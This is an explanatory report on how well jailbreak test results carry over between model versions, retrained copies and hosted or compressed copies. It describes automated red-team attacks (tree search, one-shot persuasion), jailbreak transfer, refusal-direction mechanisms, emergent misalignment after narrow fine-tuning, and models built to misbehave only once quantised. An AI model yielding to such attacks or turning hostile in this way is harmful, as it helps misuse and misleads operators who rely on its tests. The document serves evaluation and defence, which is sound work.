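Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the new model as more capable, cheaper to run and less likely to block harmless requests. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on one test of scientific work, against 24.7% for Fable 5. Anthropic also offers the same model to vetted customers as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, and reports some test results under that name. According to the announcement, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Mythos 5, and did better on most measures in an automated audit of its behaviour. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards.

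Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release reports that Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also calls Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5, but only on one test, in which an automated attacker tried to get help with cyberattacks. An insurer worried about fraud or harassment could not apply that finding to its own assistant.

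### The same attacks on three models

Nicola Franco led a study of these models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The first version, which the institute announced in *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026), covered Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. A later revision added Fable 5.1.

Franco's team started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety and economic crime. An attacker model, a second AI model with its own refusals removed, then tried to get each request past the target. The study used four families of attack, two of which it ran in full against all three models:

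- In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, looks at the target's responses and develops the most promising versions further.
- In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, giving a plausible reason for asking, and never sees how the target responds before sending it.

The other two families were repeated rewriting of a single prompt and fixed disguises such as encoding. The disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

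Five judge models examined each response that an automated scorer flagged as harmful, and the study counted a success only if at least four agreed. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), had used a majority of three judges. For the revision, the same five judges examined the flagged responses from all three models.

| Target model | Tree search | One-shot persuasion | Both together |
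|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 was about twice as hard to jailbreak as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than either. One-shot persuasion, which takes a single attempt per request, barely worked on Fable 5 but worked almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1.

### What an operator would have expected, and what Franco found

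If the insurer had run these attacks on Fable 5 and applied the results to Fable 5.1, it would have expected 426 successes in 15,652 attempts, but the study found 1,282. For persuasion alone, it would have expected 33 and the study found 597, about 18 times as many. The error also varied widely by subject. Both models faced the same requests, so the counts in this table are comparable.

| Category | Tree search, Fable 5 | Tree search, Fable 5.1 | Persuasion, Fable 5 | Persuasion, Fable 5.1 |
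|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and economic | 30 | 115 | 5 | 160 |
| Ethical and social | 81 | 137 | 6 | 112 |
| Child safety | 76 | 41 | 1 | 34 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Privacy | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| All ten categories | 393 | 685 | 33 | 597 |

Criminal and economic requests, the category closest to insurance fraud, produced 35 successes against Fable 5 and 275 against Fable 5.1. The insurer would also have misdirected its effort by relying on the old figures. Persuasion succeeded less than 1% of the time in every category against Fable 5, so a sensible team would have concentrated on tree search. The old result for privacy would have remained fairly accurate, with 6 successes against one model and 11 against the other in about 1,000 attempts. But the insurer could not have predicted from the Fable 5 results that resistance would hold for privacy but not for fraud.

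Under tree search, the failure rate for child safety, Fable 5's worst category, fell from 10.17% to 5.49% in Fable 5.1. The study cites this as evidence that targeted repairs work. But successful persuasion attacks in the same category rose from one to 34, so total successes for the two attacks barely changed, from 77 to 75. An operator who saw only the tree-search figures would have concluded that the new model was much safer for children. Anthropic's own tests don't show an improvement either. In long conversations about child safety, without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately 88% of the time and Fable 5.1 84%, a difference within the margin of error.

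### Refusing more often and resisting better

An attack can fail because the model gives no answer, or because it answers without providing anything harmful. Fable 5 returned some text in 56.1% of the matched attempts and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. Empty responses can't be harmful, so a model that answers less often will have a lower attack success rate even if its answers are no safer. If A is the share of attempts that get an answer and H is the share of those answers that are harmful, the attack success rate is

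S = A · H.

The study reports S and H for each attack, and A follows from them.

| Attack and model | Answered (A) | Harmful among answers (H) | Attack success rate (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Fable 5 | 52% | 9.74% | 5.02% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 73% | 12.07% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 61% | 0.69% | 0.42% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 80% | 9.50% | 7.63% |

If Fable 5.1 had answered more often than Fable 5 but the same share of its answers had been harmful, its jailbreak success rate under tree search would have been about 7.1%. Answering more often therefore accounts for more than half of the rise from 5.02% to 8.75%. The same calculation for persuasion gives only about 0.55%, far below the 7.63% that Franco's team measured. The study concludes that the change under tree search comes largely from fewer refusals, while the change under persuasion is a real loss of robustness.

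The second conclusion needs some care, because each value of H covers only the prompts that the model answered. Fable 5.1 answered prompts that Fable 5 would not have answered, and those were probably riskier. Even if the two models behaved identically on every persuasion prompt that Fable 5 answered, Fable 5.1 could have reached 7.63% by giving harmful responses to a little over a third of the additional prompts it answered. That rate would be high, but the published totals don't rule it out. To tell whether the models respond differently to the same prompts, someone would have to compare them on the prompts that both answered.

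It is also unclear how many of the empty responses came from the model itself. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, can trigger such a switch. Anthropic has since made them less sensitive, and expects its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session with Fable 5.1 than the previous safeguards did with Fable 5. If classifiers caused some of Fable 5's empty responses in Franco's tests, part of its low attack success rate depended on a setting that Anthropic could change without retraining the model.

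A harmful answer does the same damage whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the explanation. If the model has lost refusals, an operator may be able to restore them with its own filter on incoming requests, whereas a model that writes harmful answers to plausible-sounding questions also needs someone to check its answers.

### How well the comparison holds up

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that the attacker changed along with the target. Franco's team attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B, but attacked Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. If the newer attacker is better, it would make Fable 5.1 look less resistant to jailbreaks than it is.

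The study gives reasons to think that the change of attacker doesn't explain everything. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. The study also argues that a stronger attacker should raise success rates about equally across attacks, and should not make child-safety failures fall. But the figures it uses here differ from its own tables. It puts the rise in persuasion's success rate at 16 times, while the tables give 18 times. It reports exactly no difference in tree search's success rate among answered prompts, while the tables show a rise from 9.74% to 12.07%. It also says that child-safety failures under tree search more than halved, but they fell by 46%.

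The argument is weaker than it looks even with the correct figures. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, whereas tree search allows repeated attempts, so a newer attacker could improve persuasion much more than tree search. The fall in child-safety failures could also be due to a change in scoring. In the tree-search round against Fable 5.1, the attacker model was also the first scorer, and the five judges reviewed only the responses it flagged. If it missed more harmful responses than the scorer used for Fable 5, the count would have dropped even if the model had not improved.

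Rerunning Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle much of this, but Franco's team has not done so. For persuasion, an even simpler check is to save the attacker's messages and send the same ones to both versions, which is possible because the attacker writes each message without seeing a response. This doesn't work for tree search, because each later message depends on the target's earlier answers.

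Anthropic's own tests did not use Franco's attackers, and their results support the same direction of change. Anthropic gave the models single harmful requests in seven languages, and its system card reports how often the responses were harmless.

| Setting | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API (direct access for software), no system prompt | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Claude.ai, with Anthropic's system prompt | 99.54% | 99.53% |

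Without a system prompt, the share of responses that were not harmless rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to harmful requests framed as legitimate, for instance as academic exercises, which is the same weakness that one-shot persuasion exploits. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the system prompt almost eliminated the difference in the table. An insurer that uses the model through the API has to write its own instructions, so it can't assume the same protection.

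Disagreement among the judges is a smaller problem for the comparison between the Fable models. The most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% of flagged attempts and the strictest 20.0%, but Fable 5 had a lower rate of confirmed jailbreaks than Fable 5.1 however many of the five votes were required. The rates were 4.45% for Fable 5 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough, and 0.82% and 4.11% when all five judges had to agree. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Opus 4.8 looks worse if one or two votes are enough.

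No one has checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale. When the researchers read a small sample of Fable 5.1 responses that all five judges had marked as harmful, about a fifth began with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied what the attacker wanted. Anthropic noticed a similar pattern in its own tests, where the model would decline an explicit request and then give related practical detail. It described its grading as deliberately conservative and said that many such answers discouraged the behaviour. It is therefore debatable how many of the 597 persuasion successes would matter in practice. However, judging errors could explain the gap between 33 and 597 only if the judges were wrong far more often about one model than the other.

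Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attack families. The team abandoned repeated rewriting because of its cost and didn't run the fixed disguises, so Fable 5.1's total of 1,282 successes is not comparable with the 620 that the study reports for Fable 5 across all four. The study also left out the filters and monitoring that surround the model in a real product, and these would lower the success rates. The results are good evidence that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5 when used without extra safeguards, but poor evidence of how much easier. The smaller rise under tree search could come from the new attacker, the new scorer and the drop in refusals. The change also doesn't show that Anthropic altered its safety training, because models trained the same way can fail on different prompts.

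The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 avoids the main problem, since both faced the same attacker. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said the model performed "similarly to our previous models" on prompts related to its usage policy. Under tree search and persuasion, attacks using cybersecurity requests succeeded 134 times against Opus 4.8 and four times against Fable 5. On misinformation, however, Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models, failing 21.7% of the time. Anthropic's claim may well have been accurate for the prompts the company had in mind, but it would have been a poor predictor of either result.

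### Why another study found no universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report tests of current and previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, conducted with the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. They found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, which at first seems to contradict Franco's result.

The researchers built their attacks from 67 known techniques, such as role-play, false authority and encoding. A program combined these at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The targets were 360 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, grouped into five subjects. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight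 requests per subject and kept only those that succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again kept those that succeeded on at least half, and tested these on the full 72.

The same method found 63 universal jailbreaks among the random attacks on Grok 4.5 and 18 among those on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can detect weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000, if one exists.

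Both findings can hold because they measure different things. Franco's study counts how many individual requests get through when an attacker tailors the wording to each one. Timm and colleagues look for a single method that works on most requests in a dangerous subject. Models that comply with 8% and 3% of tailored attempts are both far below the 75% mark, so they would get the same clean result on the second test. Anthropic's proposed scale of jailbreak severity makes a related distinction between jailbreaks that unlock minor undesirable behaviour and those that unlock a wide range of harmful outputs.

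The two studies also cover different subjects. The leaderboard covers cyberattacks and weapons, where developers have invested heavily in safeguards, and leaves out fraud, harassment and manipulation, where Fable 5.1 did badly. On cybersecurity, the one subject that clearly appears in both studies, Franco also found few successes against either Fable model. The leaderboard excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including tree search, and tested models through the vendors' own APIs, with any safeguards the vendors apply there. It did not test Fable 5.1, so its results can't contradict Franco's finding about that model.

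Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Franco's study. In June it disputed a different claim, that someone had jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek, it cited its classifiers and its extensive testing before release. That defence concerns the protected service in high-risk subjects, which is closer to what the leaderboard measures.

A leaderboard result of no universal jailbreaks is useful to an operator whose main fear is that strangers will use its assistant to plan an attack. It is weak evidence that two versions are alike, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had that result, yet Franco's matched attacks succeeded 902 times against one and 426 times against the other. The weaknesses that the leaderboard did record also changed between versions. The tester found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok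 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

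## Models trained from the same recipe: an experiment with 150 models

Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but outsiders don't know how much of the training Anthropic changed between them. Measuring how well jailbreak results carry over between models that differ only by chance requires training the same model more than once. Chang, Kuo and colleagues did this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). The old and new models had the same design, training data and safety training, which is a stronger kind of equivalence than vendors usually claim.

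### How the experiment worked

A data recipe is a body of pre-training text, including the choice of which sources to mix and what to filter out. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection with three pre-training runs for each of 25 recipes. Each run produced a base model, a model that has had no post-training. The three runs of a recipe differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text.

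The researchers then gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. That made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models, each with about a billion weights. They sent every model the same 3,212 prompts, each a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak, and collected 20 responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Each model's list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt, can be called its jailbreak profile.

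To compare two models, the researchers correlated their profiles. A correlation of 1 means that the rates on the two models rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would score below 1. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b),

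where r is the measured correlation and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. To find a model's reliability, they split its 20 responses per prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two sets of rates. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 responses is 2h / (1 + h).

In one group of twelve models, copies of the same pre-training run had a measured correlation of 0.930. Typical reliability was about 0.945, and dividing the correlation by this reliability gives 0.984.

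### Same recipe, different weaknesses

| What two models share | Correlation of profiles | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other, relative to the first | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run and post-training data | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Recipe and post-training data, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Post-training data only | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

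Reordering the post-training examples left the profile almost unchanged. A new pre-training run on the same data changed it much more, and changing the data as well changed it only slightly further. The three correlations came in this order for all 25 recipes.

A correlation of 0.811 overstates how much two runs have in common, because almost any two models will refuse the bluntest requests and comply under the strongest jailbreaks. To remove this overlap, the researchers used 1,212 prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings into which an attacker inserts a request. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remainder reflected how each model responded to particular combinations of template and request. On this measure, copies of one run correlated at 0.946, while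 separate runs of one recipe correlated at only 0.421.

The recipe had more influence on how often a model failed to refuse overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 19% for the order of post-training examples, although the recipe's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Among twelve models from the main recipe, the average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, ranged only from 46% to 52%, but separate runs had noticeably different profiles.

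Reusing the same seed made the models only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one of DataDecide's runs twice, with the original seed and identical starting weights. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a test of such reruns, the weights differed after a single training step. Models from the original run and its two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for models trained from the same recipe with a new seed and 0.985 for copies of one run. A vendor that repeated its own training exactly would still produce a model with noticeably different weaknesses.

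The ranking of attacks also changed between models. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on another copy of the same pre-training run in 67% of pairs, but on a separate run of the same recipe in only 27%. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed on a separate run 25.3% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the lead was above 20 points. A customer that tested the old model with many attacks and kept only the most effective one for future checks would usually be checking the replacement with an attack that isn't the most effective against it.

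### Old failures and old passes

Jailbreaks that worked on the old model remain useful. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on others. On a model from a separate run of the same recipe, those prompts succeeded 93.1% as often as on the first model. They did nearly as well on models trained on different data.

A stricter count included only reliable jailbreaks, those that worked at least nine times in ten. About 61% of these were also reliable on a model from a separate run of the same recipe. If the insurer had five reliable jailbreaks, and each independently had a 61% chance of staying reliable, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.39⁵, or about 99%. Trying a short list of old jailbreaks is therefore an easy and effective first test of a replacement.

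The appendix suggests that refusals are no less stable across models than reliable jailbreaks. On both copies of one pre-training run, 13.9% of prompts worked at most one time in ten, and 6.1% did so on all six models of a recipe. So when both copies nearly always refused a prompt, the other four models did too about 44% of the time (6.1 divided by 13.9). The same calculation for reliable jailbreaks, using 16.2% and 6.8%, gives 42%.

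Complete reversals were also rare. Between two models from separate runs of the same recipe, about seven of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. A prompt that the old model nearly always refused is therefore unlikely to succeed nearly every time on the new one.

Old failures are still safer to reuse than old passes. The insurer uses an old jailbreak to decide what to test, so if it no longer works, only one test is wasted. An old pass is used to skip a test, so if it no longer holds, the new weakness goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

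The insurer's old failures are also useful even if only some of them recur in the replacement, whereas a clean record is reassuring only if all of it holds. Suppose the old model refused 500 attack prompts, and each has a 0.5% chance of working reliably on the replacement. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 500 refusals hold is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. This figure is only a rough illustration, because similar prompts tend to change together. It also leaves out prompts that work only occasionally, which can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

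### Why some jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak developed on one model transfers if it also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer among 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each model ten times and tested how well a prompt's average strength on one model predicted its success on another.

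The prediction worked better between models that represent text in similar ways. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, and two prompts with similar lists are neighbours. The researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in every model. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

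the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models' representations more alike, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. So if a vendor correctly claims that two models are equivalent, meaning that they work alike internally, the insurer has more reason to worry that its old jailbreaks will work on the replacement. A customer that rents a model can't measure this similarity, but the vendor could measure and publish it.

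*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) points to a more specific mechanism. It examines attacks that add a short string of nonsense to a harmful request. The strings that transferred best were mainly those that pushed the model's activity strongly away from the refusal direction, which is the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's activity can trigger a refusal, and removing it can prevent one.

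Attack strings transferred better from a Llama model that was hard to jailbreak to an easier Qwen model than in the other direction. Old attacks may therefore fail against a more resistant replacement model even when attacks designed for that model would succeed.

The refusal direction also helps explain why separate runs of one recipe have different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved a model's activity along its refusal direction, then edited the model to match the values from a separate run. Across 12 such edits, the correlation between the two models' profiles rose about halfway from the level usual for separate runs to the level usual for copies of one run. When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike. In this experiment, about half the difference between runs therefore came from how strongly each prompt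 activated the refusal direction.

### How far the experiment reaches

Chang and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion weights, and commercial models are much larger. The gap between copies of one run and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The researchers had predicted that the gap would shrink steadily with size. Three small sizes are too few to show whether it would disappear in a large model. Testing this takes a lot of computing. In an earlier study by Madaan and colleagues, ten runs at seven billion weights took about 15,000 processor-hours each.

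All the models also came from one collection and had the same kind of post-training, so other developers' methods might give more stable results. The small models gave in far more often than a current commercial model would, and a model that resists almost everything might have fewer weaknesses to change.

A human check found that nearly half of the responses the judge counted as non-refusals were really refusals, which lowered the estimated average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. These errors could distort the correlations as well as the averages. Copies of one run often give nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, and the copies would then look more alike than they are.

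To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With their labels, the correlation was 0.635 between copies of one run and 0.479 between separate runs, this time without the correction for noise. The gap was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same responses. The 95% interval for the gap with human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

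### When the base model stays the same

The correlation of 0.984 comes from models whose post-training examples differed only in order. A real update, such as the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025, can bring new data and a new reward signal, so the figure may not apply to a replacement model even when it shares a base model with its predecessor. Many replacements do share one, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that vendors seldom repeat pre-training.

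For three of their base models, Chang and colleagues replaced 110,800 of the 866,138 examples in the first stage of post-training, about 13%, with safety examples from other public sources. They kept the number of refusals of harmful requests the same and left the rest of the training unchanged. The correlation between models with the same base model but different safety data was 0.558, compared with about 0.8 for models from separate pre-training runs with the same safety data. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they now limit their conclusion about the importance of the pre-training run to cases where post-training stays fixed.

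The effect depended heavily on the type of prompt. The correlation was 0.390 on prompts from the WildJailbreak test set and 0.821 on the 1,212 prompts built from attack templates. The original safety data had included training examples from WildJailbreak, and their removal probably explains much of the difference. This suggests that a jailbreak result is most likely to go out of date when the vendor has changed the safety training on similar attacks. Customers usually can't find out whether that has happened.

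The models with the new safety data were also safer on average. Their non-refusal rate, as measured by the judge, fell from 49% to 25%. A vendor could truthfully have called them improved and said they used the same base model, but the old test results would still have been a poor guide to which prompts worked.

Chang and colleagues cite two other studies that give less reason to rely on a shared base model. Fraser and colleagues (2025) found that changing the random seed used in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changed a model's overall harmfulness, even when the examples were harmless. Lu and colleagues (2026) compared branches of one pre-training run that differed only in the last 1% of the text. After identical post-training, the branches refused differently. A vendor that says two models have "the same base" may therefore need to say whether it added any pre-training,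 however little.

Post-training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the new examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also began to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. A list of the topics in a vendor's new training data would not reveal that difference.

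The later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026 and listed in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), describes the problem as a general one with narrow training tasks. Other researchers have since produced the same problem with financial material, which is closer to the insurer's business. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

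The base model still influences the result of fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its detailed scores afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity present before fine-tuning. Removing that pattern throughout the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no such fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A base model can therefore contain a tendency that is absent from the old version's test results but appears after an update.

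The researchers deliberately chose flawed or risky training data, which a vendor would normally try to remove, so these experiments don't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. But they do undermine one common argument for reuse. Even if a vendor says that it kept the base model and changed only the coding data, the insurer can't assume that its assistant will treat claimants as it did before.

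## Hosts that say they serve the same model: compressed and substituted versions

Even the most similar models in Chang and colleagues' experiment were trained on their post-training examples in different orders. A hosting company makes a stronger claim, that it runs the exact weights the customer tested. Suppose the insurer switches to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. It tests the model on its own machines, then rents it from a host to save money. If the host runs the same weights with the same settings, all the old results still apply. But the insurer sees only the model's output, and the host has reasons to run a compressed version or a different model.

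### Why a host might change the model

Hosts most often serve an altered version of a model to save money. One method is quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four bits, so it runs on fewer processors. The rounding changes every weight slightly, which changes the probabilities the model uses to pick its next word. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may also swap in a smaller model to increase its profit, or send requests to a different version when the requested one is busy.

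Hosts may not tell customers about these changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine hosts and found that only two disclosed changes that could affect the output. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many hosts. *Forty Questions* (2026) found that some hosts there state the precision of their weights but others still don't, and that prices for one model can differ thirtyfold.

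### What compression does to answers and refusals

Dutta and colleagues compared six ways of quantising a model on seven standard tasks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one method, which stored weights at eight bits, caused almost no flips.

The flips between right and wrong answers nearly cancel out because models have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so rounding changes those more easily. This offsets the fact that, on a four-choice question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. On a broad exam-style test, the gap in probability between the largest Llama 2 chat model's first and second choices was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of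 its wrong ones.

For a model that gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, those rates would turn about 33 right answers wrong and change 46 wrong ones. If a third of the 46 became right, the score would fall by less than two points, although 48 results had flipped. Restarting the model, changing the serving software or grouping requests differently can also flip results. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by such changes.

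The effect of compression on refusals depends heavily on the method. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which two widely used methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and a third format at two or three bits changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points. No model in a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M changed by more than three points. Compression can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, according to *Silent Alarm* (2026). Other researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised. The insurer should therefore run its adversarial tests on the compressed copy that the host will serve.

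A host can also leave the weights unchanged and compress the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps while it works through a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests this kind of compression on 1,894 prompts, checking for each prompt whether a refusal turns into compliance. A customer who compared only the weights would miss the compression.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

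Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to check a host's claim from its outputs alone, called model equality testing. It works like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In most of their experiments, they used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten responses per prompt from the original weights, and ten from the host at the same settings.
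3. Calculate a distance between the two sets of responses.
4. Shuffle all the responses, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance can produce.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

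D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are responses from the original model, z and z′ are responses from the host to the same prompt, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k measures how alike two responses are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which both have the same character or word fragment. If the host's responses resemble the original's as closely as each set resembles itself, D is zero.

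For a question that allows only "yes" or "no", k can be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the original answers yes 90% of the time and the host 70%, then two answers from the original match 82% of the time, two from the host match 58% of the time, and one from each match 66% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten responses per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. A host's customers usually have to compare plain text. In that setting, the test always distinguished models from different families, but it distinguished the small Llama 3.1 from the large one only 75% of the time.

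In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one company. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the endpoints from Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies' services now.

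A failed test also doesn't prove that a host cheated or that its answers are worse. A later audit by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the method flagged one host every time because its responses lacked an opening space. When the researchers restored the space, the flags mostly disappeared.

### What later audits could and could not detect

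Zhu and colleagues designed a test that is harder for a host to recognise. It sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the host, once each, and collects 100 responses to each prompt from the original model. It scores every response by how expected its words are under the original model, then ranks the host's response to each prompt among the original model's 100. If the models are the same, the host's ranks should be spread evenly from bottom to top.

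The table shows the test's average power as the share of answers from a quantised copy rises from 0% to 100%. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

The test could not detect the mild rounding in the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, and two other tests did little better. The first test was much better at detecting the larger change in behaviour caused by a hidden system prompt designed to remove a model's refusals, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

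Gao and colleagues had found model equality testing strong against 8-bit copies, but Cai and colleagues found that its power against 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 20%. With larger models, the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy. A dishonest host can exploit this by using the substitute for only some requests. It can also treat recognisable test questions differently, or withhold the word probabilities needed for a more sensitive comparison.

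Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that claim to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and three others matched the advertised model poorly. A match is strong evidence of which model was running, but it isn't proof, and it doesn't prove that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

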